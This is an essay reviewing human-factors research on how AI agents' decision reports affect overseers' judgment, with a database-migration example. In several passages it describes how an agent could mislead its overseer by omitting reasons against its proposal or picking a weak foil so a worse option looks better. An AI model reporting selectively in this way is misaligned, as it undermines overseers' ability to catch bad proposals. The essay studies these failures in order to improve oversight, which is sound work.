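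*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the size of the explanation, using *decision sets*, which are lists of if–then rules. Participants took longer when there were more lines, more new concepts or more repeated terms, and they tended to be less satisfied with longer or more complex explanations. Their accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they took the time they needed. An overseer with only two minutes may not be able to do that, and could make errors as a result.

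Lage and colleagues continued this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), asking, among other things, whether it helps to name a recurring group of conditions. For example, a report might define a "risky night" as one with an untested backup and a payroll due by morning, then reuse the name. The name shortens the rules but adds an idea for the reader to learn. Names had slowed people down in the 2018 experiments, but Lage and colleagues predicted that they would save time. In the 2019 experiments, new concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. Counting reasons is therefore a crude way to measure a report's difficulty, because three reasons that each need a definition may take longer to read than five that don't.

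### Four reasons for a refused loan

United States credit law comes close to setting a number. A lender that refuses someone credit must disclose its main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that no particular number is required, but that giving "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

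The commentary cites no experiment to support the figure of four. The figure happens to match the estimate of how many chunks people can hold in mind, but an applicant can reread a letter as often as they like.

The rest of the commentary is stricter about which reasons a lender gives than about how many. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The lender may, for example, compare the applicant with people who only just passed and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. It need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

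An applicant reads these reasons after the decision, to find out what went wrong, correct errors in the record and perhaps do better next time. Four reasons on one side serve that purpose well. The overseer reads the reasons before the decision and can still stop it, so the reasons against it matter at least as much as the reasons for it. An agent that followed the lenders' practice would report the main reasons for its own proposal. For the database, those are the three that add up to 9.5. Even if the agent gave the largest reason against as its fourth, the overseer would see a margin of 8.

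One of the lenders' rules would carry over better. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants who have, for example, been bankrupt, and the commentary requires them to disclose that specific factor. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note more generally that there are some things people refuse to trade for anything else. If a risk to the salary run would rule out tonight regardless of the other eight considerations, giving it 1.5 points was a mistake, and even the shortest report should include it.

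## Shortening a report by answering "why this rather than that"

Cutting the reasons that carry the least weight from a report can hide how close a decision is. A contrastive report avoids this by leaving out whatever both options share. If the new server's tests add 2 points to the case for each date, they cancel out, so an overseer who never hears about them still sees the true margin.

The more considerations apply equally to both options, the more this shortens the report. In the earlier example with nine considerations and a margin of 0.5, every consideration favoured one date or the other, so asking "why tonight rather than Saturday?" would not remove any of them.

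### How the question filters the reasons

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff turned the rule into a procedure for agents that choose their actions from a *goal tree*, with broad goals at the top and single actions at the bottom. One example is an agent that fetches coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs its own or a colleague's staff card to get it. Coffee from the office of Ann, a colleague, is free and better, but Ann has to be there. Shop coffee is good but costs money.

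Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could borrow a colleague's card. It fetches its own card and makes coffee in the kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched its own card has six factors, but the answer to why it did so rather than borrow a colleague's has two.

| Factor in the full answer | In the contrastive answer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card serves this goal |
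| A staff card was available | No | The kitchen requires a card, whoever owns it |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This rules out office coffee, not a colleague's card |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This settles where to get coffee, not which card to use |
| The agent had its own card | Yes | Only one of the two actions depends on this |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This is the choice in question |

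The procedure finds the lowest goal in the tree that both actions would serve, which here is getting a staff card. It cuts the goals, conditions and choices above that point, because they would have been the same with either card.

It also leaves out the conditions for any steps the agent took before the one being asked about. Winikoff reasons that people ask about the first step that surprises them, so they must have found the earlier ones unremarkable. That is reasonable for somebody who watched the agent from the start, but an overseer who receives one request in the middle of a long task may never have seen the earlier steps.

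The foil determines how much the procedure cuts. Suppose someone asks why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop. These two actions diverge at the top of the tree, where the agent decides where to get coffee, so the same rules keep all six factors. If the question has no foil, the procedure considers every possible foil and keeps any factor it would keep for at least one of them. Going to the shop is a possible foil, so the answer to a plain "why?" also includes all six factors.

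In the database example, the same fact can be irrelevant to one question and the whole answer to another. The table uses the five considerations described earlier, on the assumption that somebody could rehearse restoring the backup before Saturday.

| Foil to moving tonight | Considerations kept | Considerations cut |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on Saturday | Disk, engineer, salary run, backup | New server's tests |
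| Moving tonight to an untested spare server | New server's tests | Disk, engineer, salary run, backup |
| Not moving at all | All five | None |

If the agent answers the question about the spare server, its report will be short and accurate, but it will not mention the salary run. Both options carry that danger, so a report on how they differ leaves it out.

An agent that guesses the foil, the alternative its overseer has in mind, may cut the wrong things from its report. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave people 15 short stories, each with a why-question and three possible foils, and asked which foil the questioner had in mind. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5.2 agreed with people's most common choice in 10 of the 15. Newer models may do better, but an agent asking to move a database can avoid most of the problem by writing "tonight rather than Saturday" in its request.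 An overseer who was wondering whether to move the database at all can then see that the report answers a different question.

Winikoff's procedure is also limited for oversight because it collects the agent's goals, the conditions that made an action possible or ruled out others, and the agent's preferences, but not the advantages of the foil. For the database, such an agent might report "I preferred tonight to Saturday", which is true but leaves out the salary run. The contrastive question doesn't justify that omission, because the salary run is one of the differences between the two dates. Winikoff notes that the method can be extended to give the basis for a preference.

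The procedure also needs a goal tree that a program can read. An agent built on a language model doesn't have one, so it would have to write the contrast itself, and it might cut differences between the options as well as what they share.

### How much shorter the answers become

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 goals and actions, up to five levels, and two to five branches below each goal, roughly matching a tree that other researchers had written by hand. For every action in every tree, a program counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each possible foil.

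The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, so the longer the full explanation, the more the contrastive one shortened it. This is probably because extra factors often come from earlier steps or from choices higher in the tree, which the two actions share. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

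This is encouraging for agents whose decisions rest on long chains of goals. But the result is a median, and some foils don't shorten the explanation at all, as in the coffee shop example. The program also counted factors without weighting them by how much each would matter to a reader.

### How people judged the shorter answers

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. The analysis covered 104 people, leaving out 30 who failed an attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about each of two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. About a third saw full explanations of what the system did, about a third saw contrastive ones, and the rest saw none.

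In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and stirs the pancake mix by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes, and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. People who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly, but in only two of the six scenarios, and one of those differences (p = 0.04) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six scenarios. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly.

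In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full one. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. Many of the full explanations also stated the obvious, such as that the goal of a robot making pancakes was to make pancakes.

At the end, participants compared the two explanations for each scenario side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The scenarios where they preferred the full explanation show that a badly chosen foil can cut information people want.

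In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The procedure used tossing the pancake as the foil, so the contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula. It left out that the first side was cooked, which someone would want to know if they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. In the other, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station instead. The contrastive explanation was that it did this instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. That is correct but omits the low battery, which is why the drone left its task. Participants could notice the omission because they had already learned about the battery from the scenario description.

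A more serious limitation of the trust scores is that both systems behaved correctly in every scenario, so greater trust was always deserved. An explanation that made people trust good and bad decisions alike would have produced the same scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. Those explanations were not contrastive, so the result doesn't show that contrastive explanations cause misplaced trust.

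### When the one difference seems too little

Even with the right foil, people may not accept the single differing factor as a complete answer. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, Wang and Zhu (2019) told 40 students about two trips by a sailboat. On the first, it drifted to one place with the current. On the second, it reached a different place with the current and a wind. They then asked what the second arrival was due to, compared with the first. The wind was the only difference, but 6 students (15%) chose it alone. Thirty (75%) chose the wind and current together, and the other four added the boat. Another 40 students, who read only about the second trip, chose the wind and current together about as often (77.5%).

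The students' answer is sensible, since the boat would not have reached that place without the current. The question's wording may also have led them to it, because asking what an arrival "was due to" differs slightly from asking why the boat arrived there rather than elsewhere.

A second experiment, with 80 other students, used pairs such as a stone that breaks a piece of glass and a lump of tofu that doesn't. About two-thirds of the answers again named joint causes, such as the stone and the glass. But the students were asked only what had broken the glass, with no explicit comparison. Wang and Zhu expect that adding "rather than" to the question would lead people to name the factor that differs, though they did not test this.

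An overseer reading the report may find a correct contrastive answer incomplete and spend some of the two minutes looking for the rest. Restoring one fact that holds for both options might prevent this with only a few extra words: "The new server is ready on either date, but the old disk may not last until Saturday." The added clause doesn't affect the choice of date, but it shows the overseer that the agent has considered whether the move is possible at all.

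### Whether contrast improves decisions

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) measured both people's decisions and how they felt about the explanations. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Some had no AI help, while others saw a recommendation with an explanation. The ordinary explanation gave all the reasons for the recommendation. The main contrastive version compared the recommended exercise with the one people were most likely to choose by mistake, which a separate model predicted from earlier participants' choices.

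Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, and the model predicts that many people would choose resistance training. The ordinary explanation covers the intensity of pilates, Natalie's goals, and her liking for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

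To choose these points, the program scored both exercises on each feature, multiplied each score by the feature's weight, and subtracted one result from the other. It dropped features with a difference of zero and kept the rest, including any that favoured the foil. The same method applied to the database would keep the salary run as a point in Saturday's favour.

Participants also did five problems without help before and after the main task. After adjusting for their earlier scores, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right afterwards, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. People evidently learned something from the contrast, but their decisions were no more accurate while the AI was helping (56% against 58% with ordinary explanations, not a significant difference).

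It also didn't help them resist bad advice. When the recommendation was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Averaged over all the groups with AI help, people got 14% of these problems right, compared with 29% for people working alone.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the choice of foil may explain this. When the simulated AI was wrong, the program compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise. The recommendation really was better than the foil, but both were wrong, and the comparison left out the right answer. An agent could do the same for the database by comparing tonight with noon on a working day. Even a report that listed every difference between those two times would make tonight look good.

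Another approach is to argue for both answers and let the reader decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this approach with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. One group read the model's verdict with an explanation. Another read one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. The paper calls this pair contrastive too, although showing both makes the text longer instead of cutting what the options share.

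When the model's verdict was wrong, people who saw the one-sided explanation were right 35% of the time, and those who saw both arguments were right 56% of the time. When the verdict was correct, the second argument did harm, and accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. The model's verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims, so the overall accuracies should be about

one side: 0.78 × 87 + 0.22 × 35 = 75.6%

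both sides: 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 56 = 69.3%

At these rates, adding the second argument raises accuracy by 21 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 14 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. If overseers behaved like these participants and an agent was wrong in 100 of 1,000 proposals, seeing both arguments would lead them to catch 21 more bad proposals but also reject 126 more good ones. That is worthwhile if approving a bad proposal does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may well be true when salaries are at stake. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

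People who read the relevant Wikipedia passages without either argument got 54% right on the claims the model had misjudged, almost the same as with both arguments. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

Later experiments with stronger models have found more benefit from two-sided argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after questioning two opposing AI advisers and 60.0% of the time after questioning one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate about little-known scientific developments raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

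In both experiments, however, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Hearing both sides is already better at a 40% error rate, according to the figures from Si and colleagues, so the results are less contradictory than they look. An agent worth deploying should be wrong much less often. The debates also took time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study averaged about 11 minutes, and each debate in the later study could run to 600 words, which most people would need more than two minutes to read.

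Miller's proposal to replace recommendations with evidence for and against each option has had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), this format made decisions more accurate than a recommendation with an explanation did. People followed wrong advice less often but ignored good advice slightly more often. Later that year, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence.

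A short contrast between two well-chosen options might give an overseer some of the benefit of a debate in far less time. The important case is when the agent proposes the worse option and the foil is better, such as when the agent wants to move tonight but Saturday is the right date. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that case and name it as a question for future work.

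## Whether a short report makes its reader overconfident

An agent that proposes the worse date may still do no harm if its report leaves the overseer unsure enough to phone the engineer, but an overseer who feels certain after two minutes won't call. So it matters how confident a report makes its reader, and whether the reader is less confident when the agent is wrong.

### Two faults in a person's confidence

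*Overconfidence* is a person's average confidence minus the share of their judgments that are right. Suppose an overseer judges 20 decision reports and estimates the chance that each judgment is correct. If the estimates average 85% but only 14 of the 20 judgments (70%) are right, the overseer is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

*Discrimination* is how well a person's confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. If the overseer was 85% confident about every report, nothing distinguishes the six mistakes from the other 14 judgments, and the confidence gives no warning at all. A colleague might average 88% on 14 right judgments and 78% on six wrong ones:

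(14 × 88 + 6 × 78) / 20 = 85

The colleague is just as overconfident, but can find more of the mistakes by looking again at the least certain cases.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right judgment came with more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The colleague's 14 right and 6 wrong judgments make 14 × 6 = 84 pairs. If the right judgment had the higher confidence in 63 of them and there were no ties, the AUC is 63/84, or 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means every right judgment came with more confidence than every wrong one.

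An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is 90% confident about ten reports and 50% confident about ten others, and gets seven right in each set. Their average confidence is 70% and they are right 70% of the time, so the averages show no overconfidence, even though their confidence was 20 points too high in the first set and 20 points too low in the second. *Expected calibration error* avoids this problem because it is calculated by grouping judgments of similar confidence and averaging the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives 20 points here.

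Poor discrimination between good and bad proposals is harder to correct than overconfidence. A company that knows its overseers are 15 points overconfident can have them double-check every proposal they are less than 95% confident in, instead of less than 80%. But if the overseers are equally confident about good and bad proposals, no confidence threshold will help them pick out the bad ones.

### When the other side is missing

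Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked 137 students to predict how 20 jurors had voted in each of six legal disputes. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually. All 137 students read a neutral summary that contained every fact in the case. Some then read both sides' arguments, while others read only one side's or none. The instructions repeatedly reminded those who had not read both sides' arguments that the jurors had.

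The reminders didn't prevent bias. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 11.3 among students who had read both sides and 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's arguments.

Each student also gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number. A narrower range means more confidence. The ranges averaged 10.4 jurors wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, so students who had read less were more confident. Their extra confidence was unwarranted, because students who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than those who had read both, and students who had read only the defendant's side were equally accurate.

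A difference of 0.7 jurors is small, but it should have gone the other way, because a person who has read only one side must also guess what the other side argued. When 203 more students watched actors argue two of the cases on video, the difference was again 0.7 (7.9 against 8.6), and their predictions were more biased than before.

The bias was also largest when the arguments on both sides were strong and evenly matched. The database decision, with its margin of half a point, is such a case, so a report that gave only the three reasons for choosing tonight would leave out the arguments against it where they matter most.

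People in the jury experiments knew they were missing something, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, didn't tell their participants that any information was missing. The 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for each option and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one option.

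People who read only one side's arguments, about half the information, rated what they had as just as adequate as the control group rated the full set, and felt just as competent to decide. About 88% of those who read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who read the case against. The one-sided readers' confidence in their advice averaged 71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for the control group. Some of them then read the missing arguments, and their confidence fell from 71 to 67.

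The experiment repeated an earlier one by the same researchers and got similar results. Its comparison of confidence was exploratory, and it couldn't measure how overconfident anyone was because the school's problem had no correct answer. But the two groups that saw only one side mostly gave opposite advice, and both were more confident in it than people who saw both sides.

Leaving out causes has a similar effect on experts. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested car mechanics with a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. This one covered reasons a car won't start, with branches such as the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. Some mechanics saw the whole tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Others made the same estimates with three branches removed, so they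 should have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

Suppose mechanics with the whole tree put 40 failures on the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 10 under "other". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then put 50 under "other". They raised that number only about half as much as they should have, to 30 in this example. The remaining 20 failures go to the branches still shown, making each visible cause seem more common than it is. People who weren't mechanics made a larger error.

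*Support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, gives a simple formula for such errors. The probability a person assigns to one option is the support they see for it, divided by the support they see for all the options. If the points in the database example stand for support, an overseer who saw all nine reasons would judge tonight to be the better date with a probability of

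9.5 / (9.5 + 9) = 51%

An overseer who knew that Saturday had some advantages, but hadn't read them, might give them a third of their proper weight:

9.5 / (9.5 + 3) = 76%

The case for tonight is no stronger in the second calculation.

Asking readers how strong they expect the other side's arguments to be can reduce the bias. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of each of two cases and, before the students predicted the vote, asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Predictions by readers of the plaintiff's side and readers of the defendant's side differed by 7.1 votes without the question and by 2.7 with it. The students rated the unseen arguments as nearly equal in strength to the ones they had read, so they had been forgetting to consider the other side more than dismissing it. The experiment did not show that the question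 also reduced confidence.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people answering two-choice questions gave more realistic confidence ratings if they first listed reasons for and against each answer. In a second experiment, writing down a reason against the chosen answer helped, but writing down a reason for it did not.

The strength of the opposing reason also matters. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments on how confidence changes when people hear a second side of a dispute. A case that other people had judged to be weak support for its own side often made listeners more confident in the opposite side. An agent that mentions only a weak objection to its proposal could therefore leave an overseer more confident than if it had mentioned none.

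### When there is more to read

Several experiments have found that longer reports make people more confident, although these results might suggest the opposite. In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic (1973) described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, people who predict how horses will finish. Each chose the 5 most useful of 88 facts about a horse's record, then the 10, 20 and 40 most useful. They then predicted the same past races with each number of facts.

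On average, the handicappers' predictions were as accurate with five facts as with 40. With more information, three of the eight got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, so the extra facts made them overconfident. Their rankings also changed more when they judged the same race a second time.

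Eight people is a small sample, but later studies found similar results. In 2008 Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie reported three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one of them, football fans predicted the results of games.

The handicappers and football fans received new facts, but an AI system can also write more words in support of an answer it has already given. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of such explanations. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all several generations old, to answer multiple-choice and trivia questions. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct.

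Answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The answer to a given question was the same in all three cases. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

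In this experiment, a short explanation produced less unjustified confidence than a long one. An overseer who reads three paragraphs about the failing disk may be more confident than one who reads a sentence, but no better at telling whether the agent is right.

A model's internal probability for its answer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78) than people did after reading its ordinary explanations (about 0.60). Steyvers and colleagues tried to convey some of this information through wording, and "I am not sure" made people much less confident than "I am sure". They then reanalysed the data using only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge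 to replace an answer they doubted, whereas an overseer who doubts an AI's move can postpone it.

### Explanations for a single AI answer

Features of an explanation other than its length also affect confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image.

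| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. The explanation raised their confidence by a modest 0.2 points without improving their accuracy. Part of that rise may come from looking at the same puzzle a third time, because no group got a third look without an explanation.

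The same paper has a result that favours explanations. Eighty people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With explanations written by the AI, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was therefore

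answer only: 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5%

with explanation: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%

In the LSAT study, people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better when they had the explanation, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The explanations may have helped because a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, as one can check a path drawn through a maze. They may also have been better than the explanations for the puzzles, since a newer model wrote them. The study measured people's trust in the AI, not their confidence in each answer, so it doesn't show whether they became overconfident.

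Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 American adults each answer eight hard factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants rated their confidence in their own final answer from 1 to 7.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence when AI was right | Confidence when AI was wrong |
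|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

When the AI gave no sources, people were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded plausible. Explanations raised confidence by 0.71 points when the AI was right and 0.55 when it was wrong, so readers still could not use their confidence to detect a mistake.

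Sources helped more than explanations did. They raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, raising overall accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6%. But they raised confidence about as much as explanations did, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, but an overseer still has to open the link to the disk's error log to learn from it whether the disk is healthy.

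An explanation may also make people less inclined to check. In Warren's *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judging factual claims looked at the underlying evidence less often when the AI explained its verdict in ordinary language. They still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions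 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Many people may not read an AI's explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. The 283 people in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. As a test of attention, one explanation included an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. It came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Still, if people only glance at explanations, some of the confidence that explanations create must come from their presence rather than their content.

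*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations, whether neutral or highly persuasive, had no clear effect on how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy. In the study, 320 people made 20 predictions each about students' grades or adults' incomes and rated their confidence. But they learned after every prediction whether they had been right, and an overseer rarely gets such prompt feedback.

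### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

People were more confident when they saw only one side's arguments in a lawsuit, but in a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, people became more confident, though no more accurate, as they received more information about a case. Brenner and colleagues reconcile the two results by proposing that confidence depends mainly on *coherence*, meaning how well the available information fits together. Oskamp's extra information mostly agreed with what people already had, whereas the second side in a lawsuit contradicts the first. Brenner and colleagues also cite work by Dane Peterson and Gordon Pitz in which people predicted how many games baseball teams would win. Those who learned that a team had good pitching but poor hitting generally gave wider ranges, a sign of less confidence.

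The jury experiment roughly tests whether confidence depends more on how coherent the material is or on how much of it there is. Students who had read both sides' arguments gave the widest ranges, at 11.1 jurors, compared with 10.8 for students who had read only the neutral summary and 10.4 for those who had read one side. If reading more always raised confidence, the students who had read both sides should have given the narrowest ranges. The 10.8 figure is the least certain, because the cases with only a summary always came first and this group's ranges narrowed as the experiment went on.

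Coherence also fits what Steyvers and colleagues found, since a longer explanation of one answer usually adds reasons that agree with each other. It fits the finding that people trusted contradictory explanations less than consistent ones.

Slovic's handicappers are harder to explain this way. Forty facts about a horse must sometimes conflict (a fast horse may have lost its last three races, for example), yet all eight experts became more confident. They may have picked out the facts that fitted a story and neglected the rest, which is how Koriat and colleagues explain overconfidence. That would also explain why their rankings changed more between attempts when they had more facts. But Slovic did not test this, and the handicappers may just have felt better informed.

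People probably take several things as signs that an answer is reliable, including agreement among the reasons, the amount of material and the presence of sources. Agreement best explains why adding information sometimes raises confidence and sometimes lowers it, but it can't explain the effect of links that nobody opened. The absence of opposing reasons can't be the whole explanation either, because a weak opposing case can raise confidence.

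For the database report, length and one-sidedness can vary separately:

| | Only the case for tonight | The case for both dates |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The disk is failing | The disk is failing, but salary payments start at six |
| Long | Three reasons for tonight, with details | All nine reasons, with details |

Brenner and Gehlbach compared something like the top left of this table with the bottom right, so their two-sided texts were also longer. Steyvers and colleagues compared the top left with the bottom left. None of these studies compared the two short reports, which are the options for an agent with room for one more clause. The clause about salaries should make an overseer less confident if coherence matters most, and slightly more confident if length does. It could also make them more confident if they think the salary run is a weak objection.

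None of these studies varied the number of causes in an explanation while holding its length and balance constant, so we don't know whether the preference for a single cause makes people overconfident by itself. The closest evidence is that students in Lombrozo's study overestimated how common a disease was after choosing it as the simple explanation.

A useful experiment would include enough bad proposals to measure how well overseers tell them from good ones. If the salary clause lowered an overseer's confidence by 15 points on every report, it would remove the overconfidence in the opening example without making the six mistakes any easier to find.

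## What people catch and miss when they review an AI agent's work

In the experiments on confidence, people mostly judged single answers. Someone overseeing an AI agent often has to judge work that took dozens of steps, any of which could have gone wrong. The trace is the fullest account of that work.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people use the trace of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The trace starts with the user's request and the agent's plan. It then describes each action, with screenshots at regular intervals and a short summary after each group of actions, and ends with the final answer.

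People seldom read an agent's full trace. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, and 10 said they often watch the agent work to catch its mistakes. Watching sometimes helped, as when one participant saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But participants mostly found traces too dense to follow and had trouble picking out the decisions that mattered. One who could not evaluate what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it."

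### Three ways to shorten a trace

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave Magentic-UI three tasks to run at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Participants could read the trace, watch the browser and correct the agent, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

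The other two tasks went better, with 5 of 10 attempts wrong when the agent collected recipes and 1 of 9 when it ordered a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items going into the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website held only two.

The second study tested three kinds of summary of the trace, again with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and whether the agent had established it. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. Participants judged whether finished work was correct and could still consult the full trace.

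| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

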